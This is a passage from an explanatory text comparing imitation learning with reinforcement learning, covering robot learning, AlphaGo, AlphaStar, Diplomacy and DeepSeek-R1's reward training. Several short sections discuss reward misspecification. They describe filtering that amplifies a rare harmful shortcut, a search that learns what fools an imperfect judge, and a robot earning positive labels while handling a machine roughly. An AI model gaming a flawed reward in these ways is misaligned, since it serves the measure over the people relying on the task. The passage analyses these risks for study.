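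The records alone can't show which kind of action is good. If 80 per cent of one demonstrator's actions are of the first kind and 20 per cent of another's are, either could be the expert. Pan and colleagues resolved this by asking an expert to check five actions, and checking just one worked about as well.

In Pan and colleagues' hardest test, only 5 to 15 per cent of each demonstrator's records came from a well-trained program, and the rest came from an early version. On a simulated four-legged robot, the records averaged a score of 1,816. Cloning scored 1,473, the new method scored 5,932, and an imitator trained only on the good records scored 5,542. On the other three tasks, the new method scored below this kind of imitator, so it mostly recovered good behaviour already in the records. The researchers also supplied the approximate share of good records. The test data fitted the method's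 assumptions exactly, whereas real people make many different kinds of mistakes.

A method can also surpass its demonstrators by seeking novelty, without any judgement of quality. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) reward a program for resembling the expert and for reaching situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. They report better results than the expert's on Atari games and simulated robots, but they only conjecture that novelty helps a learner surpass the expert. They also acknowledge that curiosity may lead a program to pursue an objective the demonstrations don't imply. Novelty often serves the task in a game, because reaching new screens usually requires playing well, but it would be dangerous for a surgical robot to seek out unfamiliar situations.

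### Robots that learn from their own attempts

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has combined imitation with labels on real machines. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model that controls a pair of robot arms from camera images and a written instruction. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then improves at a particular task as follows:

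1. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The developers calculate each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted. They label the action "positive" if this exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.
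4. The model trains on all the actions together with their labels. In use, it always receives the label "positive".

Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain, and 10 steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10 steps, so the advantage is +10.

This label avoids some of the problems with requesting a high return. In the driving example, going from A to B would count as positive even if the driver later got lost, because other drivers got from B to C. In the lottery example, the average payment is 0.5, so with a threshold of zero, the positive presses are all those of the safe button and the tenth of lottery presses that win. A model given the label "positive" would press the safe button about 91 per cent of the time and average 0.83, compared with 0.1 for a model asked for a return of 1.

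Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. On espresso and the more varied laundry task, it more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and cut failures by more than half. The comparisons included an earlier model trained purely by imitation and a version trained on demonstrations of each task but not on its own attempts. If failures fell from 20 to 10 per cent, successes would rise by only an eighth, so most of a doubling in completions per hour would have to come from working faster. The training also included human corrections, but Amin and colleagues say corrections alone can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

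These results show that practice with labels can improve on imitation in real kitchens and factories, where robots have run for hours at a time. They don't show that the robots outperformed the people who operated them during the demonstrations, because the comparisons were only with other robot policies.

The measure of success also counts only completion and time, so a robot that handled a coffee machine roughly could still earn positive labels if it finished quickly without a critical mistake. One laundry test required the collar to face up because earlier policies sometimes left it facing down. If the developer had forgotten to include the collar in the definition of success, the labels would not have discouraged this mistake.

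### Where imitation ends

Imitation learning, as defined so far, doesn't tell the system how good a result was, so every method that uses results falls outside the definition. Many researchers use the term "offline reinforcement learning" for learning from a fixed set of records with rewards. But a model that copies only successful attempts trains in exactly the same way as any other imitator.

Repeating this process makes its connection to reinforcement learning clearer. In the example of the good and bad buttons, the demonstrators average 0.18, and a model that clones only their attempts that earned a reward of 1 averages 0.50. If that model makes new attempts and a second model clones the successes, the second model averages 0.82. A third model trained the same way averages 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9. Each round is imitation, but together the rounds make rewarded actions steadily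 more likely, as reinforcement learning does. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a program that learns from the task's own reward from the start and follows the expert only while this seems useful. Demonstrations then mainly save time, and they help only if the program has the same goals as the expert.

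For safety, it matters more whether a method can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. If the model fits the records exactly, filtering or labelling them only changes how often it chooses recorded actions. For a single decision, keeping the best tenth of the records can make an action at most ten times as common, so a harmful shortcut that scores well and appears in one record in 1,000 will appear in at most one choice in 100. Three rounds of such filtering could make it 1,000 times as common, so the model might take it every time.

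| Method | Source of information about quality | What a wrong measure can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the best tenth once | Recorded results | Make a bad action up to 10 times as common |
| Decision Transformer | Recorded results and a requested return | Make it up to 1,000 times as common if one attempt in 1,000 earned that return |
| Syed and Schapire's method | A list of good features | Sacrifice anything missing from the list |
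| T-REX and D-REX | Rankings, or the assumption that noise does harm | Produce bad behaviour that nobody demonstrated |
| Novelty seeking | The assumption that novelty serves the task | The same, though the reward for resembling the expert restrains it |
| π∗0.6 | Success labels, time taken and human corrections | Shift behaviour a little in each round, and more over many rounds |

The limits in the first two rows are weaker in long tasks, where small shifts can build up from step to step. They also restrict what a model can achieve. An action that no demonstrator took still has zero probability after any amount of filtering, so cloning the best attempts could never have found the trick in Q*bert. A program that searches for high reward can find such actions, but the demonstrations then don't limit how far it optimizes a mistaken reward.

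## Imitation against reinforcement learning in games

Games are a good place to measure how much reward training adds to imitation, because a developer can train one program to copy people and another to win, then have them play each other. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of reward training, though, because the stronger program often also has a better network, more data or more time to search ahead.

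### AlphaGo's human-trained network

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. They first used behaviour cloning to train a network on 28.4 million positions from about 160,000 games by strong players, ranked 6 to 9 dan (higher is better) on an online server. In positions held back from training, the network picked the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with the previous best of 44.4 per cent.

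The researchers then copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning for a day. The copy played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for each win and a penalty for each loss. After this training, it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. The two networks had the same design and neither looked ahead, so the reinforcement learning explains the difference.

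Beating an imitator is easier than beating the people it imitated. In a tournament between Go programs, the human-trained network was rated 1,517 when it played without looking ahead. Pachi, a program that had reached 2 dan on the same server, was rated 1,298, and two programs that had reached 6 dan were rated about 1,900. These ratings put the network at roughly 3 dan, well below everyone in its data. The improved copy's 80 per cent win rate against the network is worth about 240 rating points, or between one and two dan, so the copy was probably still weaker than the demonstrators.

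### What search adds

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015 because it also searched. Monte Carlo tree search plays out thousands of possible continuations before each move. In each simulation, the program repeatedly picks the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that made the move, and *P* is the probability the network gives it. *N*(*s*) counts the simulations that have passed through the position, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts those that then made the move, and *c* is a constant. At first the search tries moves that people would make, and later it concentrates on those that have led to good results.

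When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo estimates who is winning in two ways. It runs a playout, which finishes the game quickly using a simple policy, and it uses a value network to predict the winner directly. Silver and colleagues removed some of AlphaGo's parts to measure what they contributed.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts, using simple patterns instead of the network | 1,457 |
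| Search with playouts and the imitation network | 2,416 |
| The same, plus the value network | 2,890 |

The network and the search were equally mediocre on their own, but combining them added about 900 points. The third version had learned only from human games, yet it was about 500 points stronger than the 6-dan programs. Search can therefore make an imitator stronger than many of the people it learned from, without any reward training. The search still needs information about how good moves are, and it gets this from the rules of Go, which determine who won each playout.

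Self-play contributed to the final version of AlphaGo through the value network, which learned from 30 million games that a copy of the imitation network, improved by reinforcement learning, had played against itself. The original imitation network was the weaker player, but it worked better than the copy for suggesting moves. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning favours a single best one.

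### AlphaGo Zero

A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random moves and had it play 4.9 million games against itself in three days. They also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, and used the same search with both networks.

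| | Trained on human games | Trained on self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Result when the two played | Lost | Won, after less than 24 hours of training |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the network trained by reinforcement learning, but it played worse. Move-prediction accuracy counts any move other than the human's as an error, even if it is better. The two networks may also have differed in how well they judged positions, though it isn't clear how. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network better predicted the winners of professional games, but their table gives it the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

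This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reward. At about 150 moves a game, self-play produced some 700 million positions, perhaps 25 times as many as the human games contained. The self-play data also recorded the weight the search gave every move, while the human data recorded only the move played. A far larger collection of human games would probably have narrowed the gap, but no such collection existed.

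A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone was rated 3,055, so search during play added more than 2,000 points. Without search, it was still slightly above Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 and far above the 1,517 of the imitation network from 2016. Better network design accounts for part of the difference between the two networks. In a separate test with search, two design changes each added about 600 points.

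Scientific American reported that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver called AlphaGo Zero's technique "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But another version, AlphaGo Master, began by imitating people and still beat top professionals 60–0 after it had also trained by self-play. Starting with imitation therefore doesn't limit a system to human performance if enough reinforcement learning follows. AlphaGo Master did lose to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, even though it used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked.

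AlphaGo Zero also found new moves, which averaging demonstrators' choices rarely does. It learned several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned in a different order from people, picking up ladders, a simple capturing sequence that beginners learn early, only late in its training.

### How a network learns from its own search

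AlphaGo Zero trains its network to imitate a search that the network itself guides. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same method independently and called it expert iteration:

1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. In each position, a search guided by the network looks for a better move.
3. A new network learns to imitate the search's choices.
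4. The new network guides the next round of searches.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B a probability of 10 per cent. The search tries A first, but A usually loses, so the search runs only 200 of its 1,000 simulations on A and 700 on B. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 20 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B. The next time a similar position arises, the network gives B the highest probability from the start, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

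Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They first trained a network on 400,000 moves chosen by a plain tree search. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games (54 per cent) against the search it had copied. Luck could explain a margin that small, so the network had roughly equalled the search.

The search guided by the network beat the plain search in 97 per cent of games. Extra computation doesn't explain this. Using the network halved the speed of the search, and giving the plain search twice as many simulations raised its win rate only to 56 per cent. In later rounds, networks playing without search comfortably beat the searches used to train earlier networks.

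In each round the network can hardly do better than the search it imitates, as the ceiling argument predicts. But the search improves as the network does, which raises the ceiling. Progress stops when the search no longer finds better moves than the network, or when the network can't learn what the search finds. Training a model to imitate a person who has help from the model has the same structure, with the assisted person in place of the search, but there are no game rules to determine which answers are right.

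A network's strength also depends on how much of the search's output it copies. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move the search chose and another on the share of simulations the search gave each move. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 rating points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, their shares are similar, so training puts less weight on a distinction that hardly affects the result.

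### Copying a chess engine

An imitator can play extremely well without rewards of its own if the demonstrator is superhuman. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues took 530 million positions from human games on Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish score every legal move. Stockfish produced 15 billion scores, and each took about a twentieth of a second to compute. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores. When playing, the network chooses the move with the highest predicted score, without search.

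The largest network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. The Maia bot that copied players rated 1900 to 2000 reached only about 1650 to 1690 in blitz on the same site. Both networks learned from fixed data without playing any games in training, so the ceiling on imitation depends on the teacher and is not fixed at human level.

However, the training data differed in more than the strength of the teacher. A score for every legal move contains far more information about quality than a record of one move per position. Maia's networks also had a different design. The experiment also doesn't explain where the teacher's strength came from, since Stockfish plays well because of search and the exact rules of chess, not because it imitates grandmasters.

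The copy also remains weaker than its teacher. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes the copy as a remarkably good approximation but says perfect distillation is still out of reach. Better training helps somewhat. On 10,000 chess puzzles, *Stop Regressing* (2024) closed the gap between the copy and AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by self-play, even when AlphaZero ran 400 simulations per move. The researchers used the same kind of Stockfish data and changed only how they presented the scores to the network in training.

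Self-play can also produce a network that is strong without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, and reports that it plays at grandmaster level without search. The network's 5–0 record against one player rated above 2100 is weak evidence for that level, because a player rated 2300 would win all five games about a quarter of the time if there were no draws.

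According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no language model was known by April 2026 to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words. The best was OpenAI's o3, which had won an exhibition tournament in 2025. Newer models may do better, but reward training in other fields evidently doesn't guarantee strong chess.

### Games that are too hard to learn from scratch

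In StarCraft II, players build an economy and command an army in real time, and they see only part of the map. Each step offers about 10²⁶ possible choices, and a game lasts thousands of steps. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games. They then used reinforcement learning against a "league" of many versions of the program, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

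The researchers entered AlphaStar anonymously on the game's official online ladder. The version trained by imitation had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked players. After 44 days in the league, the final version was rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the three races it played, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. The versions had the same network design and similar limits on how fast they could act, so this is one of the clearer comparisons. The ladder results don't show how well the program would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

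The imitator's 84 per cent doesn't demonstrate transcendence either, because the players it imitated may have been better than average. But even an imitator of average players can be useful for further training. Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of using the human games in shorter training runs on a single map.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
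| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program was weaker than StarCraft's easiest built-in opponent, which was rated 418. A beginner that has learned to fight with ground units usually loses when it tries aircraft, because building them and using them well takes thousands of correct steps. Reinforcement learning then steers it away from aircraft before it has learned what they can do. Human games show that the strategy exists, and the penalty keeps the program trying it. Longer training from scratch might have done better, but the results in the table suggest that human games did much more than speed up early training.

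The same problem is more severe in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. A program using ordinary mouse and keyboard controls needs 60 attack actions in a row to chop a log. If it attacked at random half the time, it would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses online videos, which show the game but not the player's key presses.

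Researchers recorded about 2,000 hours of video and actions from paid players and trained a model to infer the actions from the video. It identified 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly, partly because it could use later frames as well as earlier ones. They used this model to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second model on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

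That imitator chopped wood, hunted animals and made crafting tables, which players need for most other tools. But it made only 0.19 tables an hour, while skilled people made 5.44. Not everyone in the training videos was trying to make one, so the gap partly reflects different goals. The imitator learned to make stone tools after further behaviour cloning on recordings of paid players, who had ten minutes to build a basic house.

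After a model had learned to imitate human Minecraft players, reinforcement learning enabled it to make diamond tools, which take skilled players more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Reinforcement learning from scratch had failed even at gathering logs, so both kinds of training were necessary in these experiments. Baker and colleagues claim human-level performance on many tasks, but not superhuman performance. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly improve an imitator and still leave it no better than a skilled person.

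### When winning depends on how people play

Self-play has a further weakness in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and conquest. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so success depends on predicting what the others will do. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and must signal their intentions through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, a single DORA did no better than average among programs trained on human data. When the roles were reversed, a single program trained on human data lost badly to copies of DORA.

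In a fair two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. That guarantee doesn't extend to seven players, where several sets of strategies can each be stable and a strategy that fits one set may fail in another. Similarly, drivers who had only ever met one another might all learn to keep left, which would work until they visited a country where people keep right. More training among themselves wouldn't help. Not every game with many players has this problem, since self-play had already produced superhuman play in six-player poker.

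One solution is to pursue rewards while staying close to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) uses a method called DiL-piKL, an extension of an earlier method named piKL. Training starts from an imitation policy τ, and the program pays a penalty for departing from it. In a single decision where action *a* has an expected score of *u*(*a*), the best compromise gives *a* a probability proportional to

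τ(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*)/λ).

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose action A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, but B's expected score is 0.1 higher. The program would choose B about 11 per cent of the time with λ at 1, 23 per cent at 0.1, and almost always at 0.01. During training, the program uses a range of λ values, so it encounters both human-like play and better-optimised play.

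In a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 people, two agents trained around a model of human play had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Cicero, a system from Meta that also negotiates in written messages, plans its moves around such a model too. Diplomacy is an exception to the idea that human data mainly saves time, because the data provides information about the other players that self-play can't discover. Here too, the successful agents went beyond imitation by using rewards to improve on the human policy.

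### What a cheap, exact winner signal makes possible

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, limits its claim of learning beyond the human level to "the narrow domain of combinatorial board games". In those games, a few lines of code can determine the winner without error and with almost no computation. AlphaGo Zero had no human examples, but it had the complete rules, so it could score every finished game and compute the exact position that would follow any move. Its search depended on computing those positions.

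Most professional work can't be scored automatically and replayed the way a game can. If an expert had to spend an hour judging each of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games, the judging would take almost 2,500 working years. A business plan might take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can return to the start and try a different plan under the same conditions.

Such work can be judged by easier methods, but a search tends to find the cases they get wrong. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 legal arguments, of which one is brilliant. A judge recognises that one but also mistakes 1 per cent of the others for brilliant, so about ten of the 11 arguments the judge approves will be ordinary. If the program then trains on the approved arguments, it will learn mostly what appeals to this judge. AlphaGo's value network also made mistakes, but it learned from games decided by the rules, so training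 could correct those mistakes against real results.

Games therefore show that reward training can go well beyond human demonstrations when success is easy to check, but they give much less reason to expect this when success is hard to check. Mathematical problems with known answers and programs with automatic tests are closer to Go in this respect than legal arguments are, although a program can pass its tests and still contain a mistake.

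## Imitation against reinforcement learning in language models

Developers train language models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a base model learns to predict text, which is mostly imitation of people. In the second, developers usually combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates selected examples, with reinforcement learning, in which they can reward correct answers to mathematics problems much as games reward wins.

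The best current systems have been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so their results, including new mathematics, can't show how much each contributed. The informative experiments compare one base model before and after reinforcement learning.

For a chatbot, the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses an automatic check instead. The check can be a known answer, a set of software tests, a proof checker or a simulator's score, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

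### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of the clearest comparisons. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from a base model called DeepSeek-V3 Base and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They trained it as follows:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question. Each attempt sets out some reasoning and then a final answer.
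2. A program rewards the attempt if the final answer is right, or if the code passes its tests. It also rewards the correct layout, but it ignores the content of the reasoning.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

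Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and the only reward is for correctness. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students. Taking a vote among its answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The average human competitor scored far lower. These scores aren't clear evidence of transcendence, because the base model had also learned from the writing of professional mathematicians, who might do very well on a school exam.

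During training, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" when it started using the word "wait" much more often. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to peer reviewers' comments. In Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, one reviewer said it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model.

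### Human reasoning as a limit

Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would limit the model. They argue that a model trained to replicate human reasoning can do no better than the examples and won't explore better, non-human ways to reason. The development of their next model, DeepSeek-R1, provides a partial test of this argument.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the team therefore began R1 with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, then alternated reward training with more imitation. For the second round of imitation, the model generated many answers and the team kept the best. Material on other subjects brought the total to about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement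 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Codeforces rating (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reward only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After reward training on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After the larger set of examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
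| Finished R1, after more reward training | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

Some of these results are consistent with the idea that human examples limit a model. The finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the science questions and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 per cent against 88.1). A reward for sticking to one language made R1 easier to read but slightly worse at its tasks. But R1 was far better at competitive programming, with a rating above those of 96 per cent of human participants. The two models differed in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of the examples.

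The second row also shows that imitation can produce a large gain. Training on a few thousand examples raised a base model's AIME score from about 16 per cent to 59 per cent. How much of that gain comes from imitating people depends on who wrote the examples, since solutions written by a reward-trained model pass on what that model learned from the reward.

### Many attempts at the same problem

R1-Zero may have improved because the reward taught it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because the reward made it more consistent at finding solutions it could already produce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem.

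Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 per cent of the time and a harder one 2 per cent of the time. Reward training raises the first figure to 80 per cent but lowers the second to zero.

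| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The reward-trained model is almost four times as good with one attempt, but it falls behind with 16 attempts because it no longer produces the solution to the harder problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern with several families of models, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its reward-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the reward-trained model could.

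A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school-level problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems, and the reward-trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

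They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the reward-trained model's solutions. For the two AIME problems they examined, these solutions were among the kinds the base model was most likely to write. Making the reward-trained model's output more random narrowed the gap in coverage but didn't close it.

Later experiments found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper attributes most of the benefit of a short training run to better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reward training changed which outputs a model chose but left its internal representations of arithmetic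 errors largely unchanged.

The training procedure makes this result unsurprising. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, but only about 26 per question. If its chance of solving a question started at one in a thousand and stayed there, there was a 97 per cent chance that all 26 attempts would fail, leaving no success for the reward to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the general point that a model learning only from its own attempts can mostly just change how often it produces outputs it could already produce.

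### What reward training changes in an answer

"Sharpening" is the usual name for making a model favour solutions it could already produce. Taken literally, it means something like lowering the sampling temperature, which needs no reward. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharpening without a reward could replace reward training. They used power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, making likely answers much more likely. There are too many possible answers to list, so the method approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer.

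On MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME, power sampling improved a four-billion-parameter base model from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reward training reached 84.4. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most probable next token. The sampler worked poorly on long answers, so a better one might improve these results. Even so, a lower temperature was not an easy substitute for the reward.

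To find the choices that mattered, Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write each answer, but replaced its first choice for the next token with the reward-trained model's wherever the two differed. They differed at about 4 per cent of positions.

| Method on 120 AIME problems | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
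| Base model forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% |
| Base model with 4 per cent of tokens replaced | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% |

The replacements recovered nine-tenths of the improvement. Starting with "Alright", as the reward-trained model usually did, recovered about a third on its own. But forcing the base model to write "Wait", as reward-trained models often do before checking their work, made its performance worse. The rule interrupted the model even when its reasoning was good. The reward-trained model seems to have learned when to stop and check, which a simple rule about words couldn't reproduce.

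Replacing tokens early in an answer also changed everything the base model wrote afterwards, which made the mixed answers almost twice as long as the base model's. With 256 attempts, the base and reward-trained models each solved about 61 per cent of the problems, while the mixture solved 67.5 per cent. The mixture's lead over the reward-trained model is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over the base model could be. The reward-trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own results with many attempts suggest.

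### The case that rewards add new abilities

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that reward training can expand what a model can solve if it continues long enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reward training, describes their recipe as more training steps, a wide range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. The reference model is an earlier copy of the model being trained, and training penalises moving too far from it, so resetting it lets the model keep changing.

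*What Broke & Why* did not test that recipe. It used a standard one, and the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts while the reward-trained model solved 19. Thirty problems are too few to detect a small difference. The developers cancelled a longer run because of these scores, so they never found out whether it would have helped.

The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on what the model could do beforehand. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) explains the ProRL result by noting that long training can expand a model's abilities on unfamiliar tasks that it initially does badly. If the base model was trained on millions of mathematics solutions, reinforcement learning has less to add in mathematics than in an unusual kind of puzzle.

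Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. Developers commonly train on eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's estimated chance of success is one in eight, which makes it practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches, so that it no longer solves some other problems. In one run, most of the benefit came early. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, accuracy on one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

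After that kind of training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance probably explains part of this. A model with a one-in-500 chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 60 per cent of the time, so retesting the unchanged base model would also appear to reveal new abilities.

In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Yuan and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult problems rose above the base model's. Because there were no successes to reinforce, the training can only have made wrong attempts less likely, which left more probability for other attempts.

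Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a larger improvement by combining reward training with imitation of a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model solved very rarely or never, had it imitate the teacher's solutions, and then continued with reward training. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. Imitation gave the model the ideas it lacked for questions on which every attempt had failed, and reward training made it use those ideas more consistently.

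### Steps and whole tasks

A model can also gain an ability by getting better at the parts of a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training makes a model more reliable at small steps, which then lets it solve long problems for the first time. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and the base model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It solves the problem about six times in a million, so 256 attempts give it a 0.15 per cent chance of solving it at least once. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the ten-step problem 35 per cent of the time.

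The training in this example only sharpened the model's performance on individual steps, but it looks like a new ability when judged on the whole problem. A language model gives almost every string of text some probability, so no solution is strictly new to it. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would eventually contain every correct solution. Their claim is about what a model can solve in a practical number of attempts, and by that standard the base model could not solve the ten-step problem.

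A rise in pass@*k* doesn't prove that a model has learned a new way to reason. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower the number of problems it solves in a given number of attempts. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts to once in 100, its pass@256 on that problem rises from about 3 to 92 per cent, even if it has learned no new strategy.

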